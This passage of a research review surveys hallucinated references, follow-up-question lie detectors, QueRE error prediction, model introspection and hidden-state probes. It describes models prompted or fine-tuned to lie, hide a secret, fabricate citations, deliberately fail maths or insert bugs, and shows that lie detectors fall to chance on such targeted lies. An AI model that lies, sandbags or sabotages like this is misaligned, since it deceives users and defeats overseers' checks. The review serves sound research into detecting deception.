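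Newer evidence is consistent with this, and suggests that models invent more references when a prompt asks for more than they can recall. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got 55.2% of titles right when asked for five references and 34.4% when asked for fifteen. Across their models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026), a smaller study of 36 documents, found that stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid references.

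Missing knowledge also sets a limit on what better generation can achieve. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect generating text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai also worked on the 2023 experiment. For a base model, they prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

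Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated texts that are wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts misclassified when the model's probability for each text is used to label it valid or wrong, in an equal mix of the two. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are.

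If both correction terms are close to zero and a model misjudges 10% of the mix, at least 20% of what it generates will be wrong. A model that can't tell real titles from invented ones will therefore generate invented ones. But a model may also generate mistakes that it could recognise. The theorem is less informative about chat models such as GPT-4, because their later training can make $\delta$ large.

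Facts that follow no pattern are especially hard to judge. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Authorship of obscure papers is presumably similar. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

Kalai and colleagues blame later training for models' tendency to guess instead of acknowledging such gaps. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score. They suggest telling models how confident they should be before answering, and basing the penalty for mistakes on that threshold. With a required confidence of 75%, for example, a wrong answer would lose three points.

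### Invented references in newer models

Models from 2026 invent fewer references than GPT-4 did, even without search. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They matched 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model reasoned at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. Another 8% to 9% were possible matches. The remaining 12.4% at low effort and 6.8% at high effort were unresolved, though some of these may be real publications missing from the databases.

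At high effort, the summaries of the model's reasoning contained more doubts and checks. But at a given effort level, references were no more accurate when the summary contained more checks. So a model's description of its own checking seems to be a poor signal of whether a particular list is reliable.

Smaller models do worse, though how much worse depends heavily on the scoring. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared ten models without search and counted a reference as hallucinated unless it closely matched a database record. A looser threshold also accepted probable matches, and an automated check with web search found that 71 of 75 of those were genuine:

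| Share counted as hallucinated | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Many of the references counted as hallucinated under the strict threshold are therefore probably real papers with wrong details. But the overall rates seem to include prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from. When models had to recall references themselves, the strict rate was 55.0% for foundational papers and 74.1% for recent ones.

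Naser also tested consistency more simply than Agrawal and colleagues did, by asking for the whole list three times. References that appeared at least twice matched a real record 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once. Agreement between models also helped identify real references. Titles that only one model gave matched 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for those that three or more gave. If these figures include the supplied lists, they overstate the benefit, because models choosing from real papers will repeat real papers.

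Repetition looks much less useful for GPT-5.5. Mobini and colleagues' counts imply that about 89% of the low-effort references that reappeared at high effort were verified, compared with about 72% of the rest. Keeping only the references that reappeared would discard 58% of the verified ones. A good model can give two different lists of real papers, so a reference that appears only once isn't necessarily suspicious. Asking who wrote each paper avoids this problem, but neither study tried it.

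Another of Naser's results makes it unclear how much self-questioning depends on the model's knowledge. A classifier given only the text of a reference, including features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name, detected hallucinated references with an AUROC of 0.876. It averaged 0.834 on references from models left out of its training. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.878, because the classifier was trained on tens of thousands of labelled references and used more than the title. But they show that invented references can look different from real ones, and a model answering a direct query could be relying on those differences.

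### Looking references up

An assistant with search can check a reference by looking it up. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web. The model caught every non-existent case and 82.8% of citation errors overall, nearly 20 percentage points more than without search. *CiteAudit* (2026) goes further and instructs the model to judge whether a paper exists from the search results alone, not from memory.

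Language models can get references wrong even when they can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for full bibliographic entries for 931 real papers, given their titles and authors. With search on, 83.6% of the fields were right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests that the models still relied on memory. After the models revised their entries using records fetched by an ordinary program, 78.3% of the entries were completely correct.

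Asking who wrote these papers would have missed most such errors, because the papers exist and the prompt already names an author. The method tests whether a work is familiar to the model and does not check its year or page numbers.

Many invented references still get past authors and reviewers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of the year had fabricated references, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Looking references up in a database is the better remedy, and Agrawal and colleagues themselves note that consulting an index would be more accurate than their method, which they call "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

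Indirect questions are more useful where no index exists, for example to check a claim about a little-known event. Agrawal and colleagues suggest asking for notable details in separate sessions and comparing the answers. They didn't test this, and it would also miss mistakes that a model repeats every time. Also asking a second model would probably catch some of those.

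## Follow-up questions that reveal lies and wrong answers

Some follow-up questions help detect lies even though they are unrelated to the suspected statement. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a factual question, then asked it questions such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?" and "Does lying make you feel sad?" Using only the yes-or-no replies, a simple classifier could often identify whether the first answer had been a lie.

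### Making models lie

Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This excludes errors such as invented references, where the model may have no true answer to give. Their criterion doesn't require an intention to deceive, which is hard to define for a language model.

The researchers produced most of the lies by telling a model to lie. GPT-3.5 might then say that the Eiffel Tower is in London. Some prompts also showed the model how to think a lie through before stating it, which made it lie more often. To produce lies without instructions, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and two LLaMA models to give false answers, and wrote 26 role-playing scenarios that include a reason to lie. In one, a customer asks a salesperson about the battery life of a phone known to have a poor battery. Each scenario has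 a second version with no reason to lie.

Confronting the model doesn't expose its lies. GPT-3.5 stood by them in more than 80% of its replies to questions such as "Are you sure about that?", and it never admitted lying when asked "Did you just lie?"

### Forty-eight questions

The lie detector works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question, truthfully or not.
2. The detector adds one follow-up question to the conversation and records whether "yes" or "no" is the model's more likely reply.
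3. It resets the conversation to the suspected lie and repeats this with the next question, so no reply can influence another.
4. A logistic regression, the linear aggregator described at the start of this report, turns the 48 replies into a probability that the answer was a lie.

The follow-up questions never change, and they are of three kinds:

| Kind | Number | Example | Reply that suggests honesty |
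|---|---|---|---|
| About lying | 24 | "Does it feel bad to say things that aren't true?" | yes |
| Factual | 10 | "Is Venezuela located in Asia?" | no |
| Ambiguous | 14 | "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" | no |

The detector doesn't need the true answer to the original question, but it needs labelled lies to learn its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues used 1,792 answers from GPT-3.5, about half of them lies. As few as 30 were enough for an AUROC above 0.9 on lies of the same kind.

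Some of the weights are hard to justify by reasoning about honesty. A model scores as slightly more honest if it calls its own previous statement false, or if it says that Borges wrote "To be, or not to be". These weights are small, but they are a reason not to treat the replies as admissions of lying.

### How well it works on other lies

Pacchiardi and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and applied the detector to lies unlike those it had learned from:

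| Source of the lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.94–1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B, told to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.75–1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to lie (five versions) | 0.46–1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, sales and other role-playing scenarios | 0.76 |
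| GPT-3.5, sycophantic answers | 0.42 |

The classifier was trained only on GPT-3.5, so its results on other models are impressive. It is weaker at detecting lies that a model tells without being instructed to, which are the lies people would most like to catch.

The detector did worse than guessing on sycophantic answers, where GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer because the user had suggested it. Its score rose to 0.74 when it received the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the reply itself, since a lie can make "yes" somewhat more likely without changing which of the two is more likely. Both scores come from only ten questions in each of six datasets. The paper's appendix also assigns them to a different experiment and gives 0.69 and 0.77 for sycophancy, so the sycophancy result is uncertain.

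Even with a high AUROC, the detector needs a suitable cut-off before it can be used. Some kinds of lie needed a different cut-off from others, and finding the right one takes labelled examples of that kind of lie.

### Why nonsense questions work

To see which questions mattered, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate detector on each kind. These are the AUROCs using log-probabilities:

| Source of the lies | About lying | Factual | Ambiguous |
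|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about one topic only | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Sycophantic answers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Other models, told to lie | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

In the role-playing scenarios, the ambiguous questions did almost as well as the questions about lying, and on the fine-tuned models they did better. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't understand why. They find this encouraging because even a skilled liar would struggle to fake honesty on questions that have no honest answer.

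Many of these questions have a sensible answer, though. One asks whether blob fish can dance ballet under fried cucumbers made of dust storms, and the answer is no. For 12 of the 14 ambiguous questions, "no" is the reply that suggests honesty. Agreeing to nonsense might therefore reveal that a model has started saying false things, just as placing Venezuela in Asia would. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it doesn't explain the questions that ask the model to flip a coin or pick a word at random.

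Follow-up questions might reveal a lie only because the model keeps lying when it answers them. To test this, researchers tried to get GPT-3.5 to lie once and then tell the truth. Only two of 16 prompts worked. With those two, the answers to factual questions gave no sign of a lie, as expected. The average estimated probability of a lie was 0.55 based on the questions about lying and 0.33 based on the ambiguous ones, compared with 0 after honest answers. So some signal remains after the model stops lying, but two prompts are weak evidence.

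Other experiments suggest that the detector responds mainly to whether the model is disposed to lie, and less to whether it just did. Across a range of hand-written prompts, its score had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model lied in answer to later questions. It raised the alarm after an instruction to lie, before the model had said anything false. It often missed a real lie if the user had since asked for the truth. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the score stayed low. (One example in the paper contradicts this pattern as printed. After two nearly identical requests to stop lying, the detector gave scores of 76% and 17%, but the model went on to lie 1% and 28% of the time.)

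The training data favour a detector that responds to general dishonesty rather than to particular lies. The researchers chose prompts that made GPT-3.5 defend its lies when questioned, and the instruction to lie stayed in the conversation while the model answered the follow-up questions. The fine-tuned models had no such instruction. But in two of the four GPT-3 tests, the lies came from a model trained only on lies and the truths from one trained only on truths, so a detector of general dishonesty would pass those two tests.

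### The same detector on models of 2025 and 2026

If the detector depends on a general disposition to lie, it should fail on a model that is honest about everything except one secret. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) provide a good test of this in *Did you lie?*. They studied open models with up to a trillion parameters and used log-probabilities to train a new version of the detector for each one. They set the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

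They first used trivia questions with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5. Across 29 models, the detector scored between 0.74 and 0.94, with a median of 0.81, and it tended to do better on more capable models. So the method still works on prompted lies, but it can't be applied to models such as gpt-oss, whose reasoning can't be switched off.

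The harder test uses 13 fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each of which hides something from the user. One uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, as if it knew she was a woman, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. Others fabricate citations or deliberately fail at maths. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed the opposite of what it told the user.

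On these lies, the detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.50 and its AUROC 0.62, compared with 0.85 and 0.93 for prompted lies. In the paper's results for individual models, the detector scored 0.76 and 0.80 on prompted lies for the two original Qwen models, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller than reported, but accuracy on these lies is still at chance. Cooney and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, also showed near-chance accuracy in many settings.

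Another experiment suggests that the type of lie, rather than the fine-tuning, explains the low accuracy. When an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B was given the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt, balanced accuracy was still only 0.51, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70. Hiding one fact doesn't require a model to make mistakes about unrelated topics such as Venezuela.

The 2023 result for lies about a single topic, an AUROC of 0.98, isn't clear evidence against this, because GPT-3.5 also lied about other topics. It gave wrong answers to 27% of the other questions, compared with 9% of questions when instructed to be honest.

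When the model's reasoning is available, reading it works better. GPT-5.5 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies when asked to judge from the full transcript whether the model had lied. That figure is inflated because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

### Predicting wrong answers

Most wrong answers aren't lies, but QueRE, a method by Sam and colleagues, uses follow-up questions to find them too. It asks the language model roughly 50 questions after each answer and feeds the probability of "yes" for each into a linear model. The researchers wrote nine of the questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and had a GPT-4 model write another 40. The linear model also receives the language model's confidence before and after it answers and, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of each option.

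The clearest gains were on school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (CodeContests). These are the AUROCs for predicting whether GPT-4o-mini's answer was right:

| | GSM8K | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "Do you think your answer is correct?" | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Linear model on the likeliest tokens' probabilities | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| QueRE | 0.73 | 0.79 |

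*Semantic entropy* samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. It needs no answers labelled right or wrong, whereas QueRE was trained on up to 1,000 of them. The linear model on token probabilities was also trained on labels but hardly beat guessing, so labels alone don't explain QueRE's lead. The single question in the first row is close to P(True), so the model's direct rating of its answer doesn't explain the lead either.

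QueRE's lead is small or absent in some tests. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, QueRE scored 0.77 and semantic entropy 0.75. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, QueRE scored 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 from checking how often ten sampled answers agree. Results were similar on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, at 0.71 and 0.72. None of the models in the study reasons at length before answering, and models that do may behave differently.

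### Replies compared with hidden states

Sam and colleagues also compared QueRE with a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the last token. This is possible only with open models. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | QueRE | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
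| CommonsenseQA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The table shows that QueRE beats one simple way of reading hidden states, and only on some tasks. It doesn't show that a model's replies contain more information than the hidden states that produce them. The classifier it was compared with uses a single hidden state, while the follow-up questions make the model process its answer about 50 more times. That classifier also has to learn thousands of weights from 1,000 examples, so it can easily fit noise.

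The classifier may have scored so high on the first two datasets by detecting how an answer was phrased rather than whether it was correct. On SQuAD, an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference word for word, so "He was born in Paris" would be marked wrong if the reference is "Paris". If Llama's phrasing varied more than that of the GPT models, this would help explain why QueRE did so much better on Llama, but Sam and colleagues didn't test it.

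Moving the classifier to a new dataset gives a better idea of what it has learned. These results are again for Llama 3 70B:

| Trained on → tested on | Hidden state | "Do you think your answer is correct?" | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Natural Questions | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Natural Questions → SQuAD | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The classifier trained on hidden states did not carry over. QueRE's classifier did, but in one direction the most obvious question alone could account for almost all of its success. The other questions seem to help most when there are labels from the dataset where they will be used. On SQuAD, the classifier transferred fairly well from a smaller Llama model to a larger one, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 for the single question.

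### How many questions, and which ones

A few questions give most of the benefit. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. The full set reached 0.95 but took about five times as long.

The choice of questions matters surprisingly little. Sam and colleagues had a GPT-4 model write one set of 40 questions as varied as possible and another in which many questions were rewordings of each other. The varied set wasn't consistently better. In a weighted sum, a question helps if its signal adds information the others lack, and apparently you can't tell from its wording whether it will.

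Even unrelated control sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest, helped predict errors on all three datasets where they were tested.

Some companies don't let users see the probabilities of a model's replies. In that case one can ask each question $k$ times and use the share of "yes" replies:

$$\hat{z}_j = \frac{\text{number of "yes" replies to } q_j}{k}, \qquad \text{typical error} = \sqrt{\frac{z_j(1 - z_j)}{k}}$$

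If the true probability is 0.5, 25 samples give a typical error of 0.1, and 100 samples give 0.05. Sam and colleagues prove that, with $n$ labelled examples, the weights approach their ideal values at a rate of

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited examples. The second comes from noise in the estimated probabilities, and it shrinks only if $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$. Collecting more labels while keeping $k$ fixed therefore isn't enough to guarantee good weights.

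In a test with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, estimating the probabilities by sampling lowered QueRE's AUROC by less than 2 points. QueRE scored only 0.59 with the exact probabilities, and guessing scores 0.5, so a loss of 2 points would remove more than a fifth of its advantage.

### Knowledge or a statistical trace

QueRE's list includes "Can you create images?" and "Are you capable of generating poetry?" The true answers don't depend on whether the model has just solved a maths problem correctly, so if the replies help to predict errors, their content can't be the reason. The preceding conversation must have raised or lowered the probability of "yes", and the linear model has learned which shifts tend to accompany mistakes. The sentence about the forest isn't a question, so it can only work in this way.

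Many things could cause such a nudge. The model may represent its own uncertainty, and this may affect every reply. Or the nudge may reflect the topic, the length of the answer or an unusual format, any of which can be associated with errors. In that case the classifier has learned which questions are hard or which answers look odd, and the model needn't have any information about its mistake.

The replies contain a lot of information unrelated to what the model knows. With the same method, Sam and colleagues could tell whether a response came from a Llama 3 8B model stored at 32 bits per parameter or from a copy rounded to 16 bits, with an AUROC of 0.97, even though the two versions presumably know the same facts. The method also distinguished GPT-4o-mini's responses from those of three other models almost perfectly.

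This sensitivity complicates another of their results, which resembles lie detection. They secretly instructed GPT-4o-mini to insert bugs into its code, and QueRE distinguished the sabotaged model from the normal one every time. It was also 93% accurate when the instruction was to answer BoolQ questions wrongly. The classifier may have recognised traces of the instruction rather than of the sabotage. It doesn't react to every instruction, however. A classifier was only 54% accurate at distinguishing the normal model from one told to be "a helpful and cautious assistant".

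A statistical trace is as useful as knowledge for choosing which answers to check, as long as conditions stay the same. The difference matters when conditions change, or when the aim is to show that a model knew better. One control would be to give a second model the same question and answer, ask it the same follow-up questions, and test how well its replies predict the first model's errors. If they predict those errors as well as the first model's own replies do, the information is in the text and the first model has no special insight into its own answer. Neither Pacchiardi and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues report such a test.

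### Do models have special access to themselves?

Research on *introspection* has used a version of that control. Here, a model introspects if it can report facts about itself that another model couldn't work out from the same evidence.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour. In one example, the model sees the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and must give only the second letter of the country it would name next. The researchers then ask it separately for the next country. If it answers "Togo", the correct prediction was "o".

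Models were poor at this until the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then trained each model to predict another, using the same number and mix of examples:

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

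Each model predicts its own answers better than the other model does, so the result can't come from one of them being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more training data wouldn't have closed the gap. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its own answer internally and then reads off that answer's second letter. If so, the model is answering a two-step question without writing down the first step.

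Song, Mahowald and Hu doubt that such results show special access in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because the two models differ. They ran a stricter test, which compares a model with a nearly identical one, on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. These included pairs that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

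They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model's implicit preference is the difference between the log-probabilities it gives the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A model's stated preference, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$, is the corresponding difference between the two options when the model is asked which sentence is better English. If models can introspect, a model's stated preferences should match its own implicit preferences more closely than they match its twin's.

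A model's stated preferences matched the implicit preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but the model had no further advantage in matching its own. Within a single model, the correlation between stated and implicit preferences never exceeded 0.25, although both usually identified the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result. It included random strings of words with no correct continuation, so that models couldn't agree just because both were right.

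The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues tested models without any training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training. Another experiment by Binder and colleagues comes closer to the twin test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour, without training it on any further questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The old and new versions of GPT-4o are closely related, so similarity is a weaker explanation here. But fine-tuning might have shifted the predictions and the behaviour in parallel, without one depending on the other.

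Any special access is also narrow. The trained models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy either. Llama predicted whether it would give in to challenges such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5%.

QueRE and the lie detector question models that weren't trained in self-prediction, so there is little reason to treat the answers as reports of what the model has observed about itself. Such reports can be unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, it said it had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one. It also falsely admitted to traits such as fabricating citations in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them, compared with at most 2.5%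 for two newer Qwen models. The Qwen models' low rate isn't evidence of introspection, because a model that denied everything would have a rate of zero.

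## Facts and statistics found in a model's hidden states but not in its answers

Follow-up questions can draw out more of what a language model has stored. Researchers can also bypass its answers and train a probe on its hidden states, as Dai and colleagues did when they looked for traces of a solution to the card puzzles. This has also worked for simple facts and statistics. For example, a language model usually guesses poorly when asked what share of mortgages is overdue in a US county, but a linear model trained on its hidden states can often give a better estimate.

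In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used 46 statistics to test whether models' hidden states contain information that their answers don't. The statistics cover 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 listed US companies. All the figures date from before the models' training data ended, so the models could have seen them.

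### Estimating a statistic from a hidden state

The main experiments use Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024:

1. The model gets an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The number it writes next is its text answer.
2. The researchers record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, taken from layer 25 of 32. It is a list of 4,096 numbers.
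3. A ridge regression, which is a linear model that keeps its weights small, learns to predict the true figure from this list.
4. The regression then makes estimates for places it has not seen. For US counties, the training and test places are always in different states.

The score is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put all the places in the right order and about 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. Since only the order counts, the regression can't score better just by correcting numbers that are always too high or too low.

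| Statistic | Text answer | Regression on hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Population (US counties) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate (US counties) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Income per person (US counties) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue (US counties) | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people (US counties) | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| School leavers qualified for university (Germany) | 0.07 | 0.65 |
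| Total assets (US companies) | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio (US companies) | −0.03 | 0.60 |

The regression did better on 39 of the 46 statistics and tied on one. The text answer did better mainly on common statistics such as population, where the model recalled many of the exact figures. For less common ones, the model gave the same few numbers for many different counties. A larger model didn't remove the gap, as the regression's average lead on the US data was 16 points for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

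The hidden state probably contains general information about a place, such as how rich or rural it is, rather than a memorised figure for overdue mortgages in each county. The regression learns from the labels how this information relates to mortgages. Buckmann and colleagues interpret their results similarly. When the prompt contained only a company's name and the year, the regression did as well on most company statistics as when the prompt named the statistic. On this interpretation, each number in the hidden state works like the answer to an auxiliary question that nobody had to write, and the regression aggregates the answers.

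The regression was also more accurate than the text answer within most of the larger states, on every statistic the researchers could check except population, so it isn't just learning which parts of the country are rich. The hidden states also improve estimates based on ordinary economic data. When the researchers deleted some figures and estimated them from the same county's other statistics, including the hidden states reduced the average error by 14%.

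The method needs few labels. With 25 labelled places, it already beat the text answer on most statistics, by an average of 5 points.

### Comparison with a reasoning model

Written reasoning might let a model combine the same general information by itself. Buckmann and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025, and Qwen2.5-32B, the non-reasoning model it was built from. For each statistic, they asked both models about 500 places or companies.

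QwQ did much better than Qwen2.5 on the three county statistics where Qwen2.5 was weakest, but was not consistently better overall. The regression on Qwen2.5's hidden states beat both models' text answers on most statistics. It also took far less computation than QwQ's answers, since QwQ wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer and Qwen2.5 only 8.

QwQ tried to reason from general knowledge, but some of what it recalled was inconsistent. In one answer about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it put the national rate at 3–4% and later at about 1.8%. The regression also had an advantage over QwQ because it learned from true figures for other places. The paper has no results for models from 2026, which reason much better than QwQ.

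### Estimating a statistic without labels for it

If the regression needs true figures for the statistic it estimates, some of its success comes from those figures. Buckmann and colleagues therefore tried to estimate a statistic without its true figures, by training a small neural network on the hidden states and true values for all the other statistics in a dataset and applying it to the one left out. These estimates were usually less accurate than the model's text answers. Training on the same statistic from other countries, such as unemployment in the UK and the EU to estimate unemployment in the US, also did worse on average.

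What worked was adding the model's own answers to the training data. For place $i$ and statistic $v$, the network learns to predict

$$y^{\dagger}_{vi} = \begin{cases} \text{the true value} & \text{if } v \text{ is another statistic} \\ \text{the model's text answer} & \text{if } v \text{ is the target} \end{cases}$$

The resulting estimates beat the text answers for almost every statistic, by an average of 7.2 points. It may seem strange that a network can learn from bad answers to give better ones. Suppose each text answer is the truth plus an error. A network that predicts the answer from the hidden state $h$ learns roughly

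$$E[\text{answer} \mid h] = E[\text{truth} \mid h] + E[\text{error} \mid h]$$

Errors unrelated to the hidden state average out over many places. If the model answers 4% for one poor rural county and 9% for a similar one, the network learns to predict a value in between. Embroid uses the same principle when it corrects a prediction using its neighbours' predictions. Systematic errors remain, so if the model overestimates unemployment in all rural counties, the network will too. Training also has to stop early, before the network memorises individual answers.

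This is the best evidence in the paper for latent knowledge, because nobody supplies a true value for the target. But the gain is well below the regression's average lead of about 18 points when it trained on true values for the target. The network is also given the true values of other statistics for the places it is tested on, so it may learn that a county is poor from its income and not from the language model. A version trained only on the model's own answers would show how much the other statistics contribute.

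In another test, the regression learned from figures for US states and then estimated the same statistics for counties. Its estimates were more accurate than the text answers for most of the statistics, but for population they were less accurate than guessing.

### Small models as text classifiers

The same kind of readout works on judgements about a text. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, used 17 tasks such as detecting spam, irony or the sentiment of financial news. They gave Llama 2 7B a prompt containing each sentence and the question, then trained a logistic regression on the final hidden state. They compared this with prompting GPT-4 directly. Both models are from 2023 and long out of date.

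Llama's own answers were usually much worse than GPT-4's. With 100 labelled examples, the regression on Llama's hidden states was better than GPT-4 on average, and with enough examples it beat GPT-4 on all but four tasks. With only ten examples, it beat Llama's own answers on nine tasks.

The regression may owe some of these wins to its labelled examples, since GPT-4 received none. On clickbait headlines, GPT-4 was 72% accurate and the regression reached 86% with ten examples, which may mainly have shown what the makers of the dataset counted as clickbait. On a harder task, judging whether central bankers' statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, the regression reached only 63% after 400 examples, while GPT-4 reached 67%.

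As a control, Buckmann and Hill ran a regression on the scores Llama gives to possible next tokens instead of on its hidden state. This regression often beat Llama's own answers but did less well than the one on hidden states. So in these tasks, the output scores contained some but not all of the useful information.

### Turning a model's leanings into a starting point

Output scores can be useful even when a model can't make good predictions itself. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi, 2026) uses them to help a small regression trained on unrepresentative data, such as records that leave out certain age groups. Its method, LoID, measures whether the scores indicate that each variable raises or lowers the outcome, without asking the language model about individual patients or customers.

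For each variable, the model reads ten unfinished sentences such as "The impact of age on stroke is". The researchers compare the probabilities of the next word being "positive" or "negative":

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ln\frac{P_i(\text{positive})}{P_i(\text{negative})}$$

If "positive" is three times as likely as "negative" in every sentence, $\mu_j$ is about 1.1. This becomes the *prior* for that variable's weight, a starting value that the data can change. The more this ratio varies across the ten sentences, the more easily the data can move the weight away from the prior.

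The table shows AUROCs for the six yes-or-no datasets not used to tune the method. The neutral prior starts every weight at zero. In AutoElicit, an existing method, the language model writes its priors in text.

| | No prior | Neutral prior | AutoElicit | LoID | Representative data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.609 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
| Cervical cancer | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.570 | 0.681 | 0.870 |
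| Kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.715 | 0.320 | 0.901 | 0.993 |
| Diabetes | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.963 |
| Credit | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.790 |
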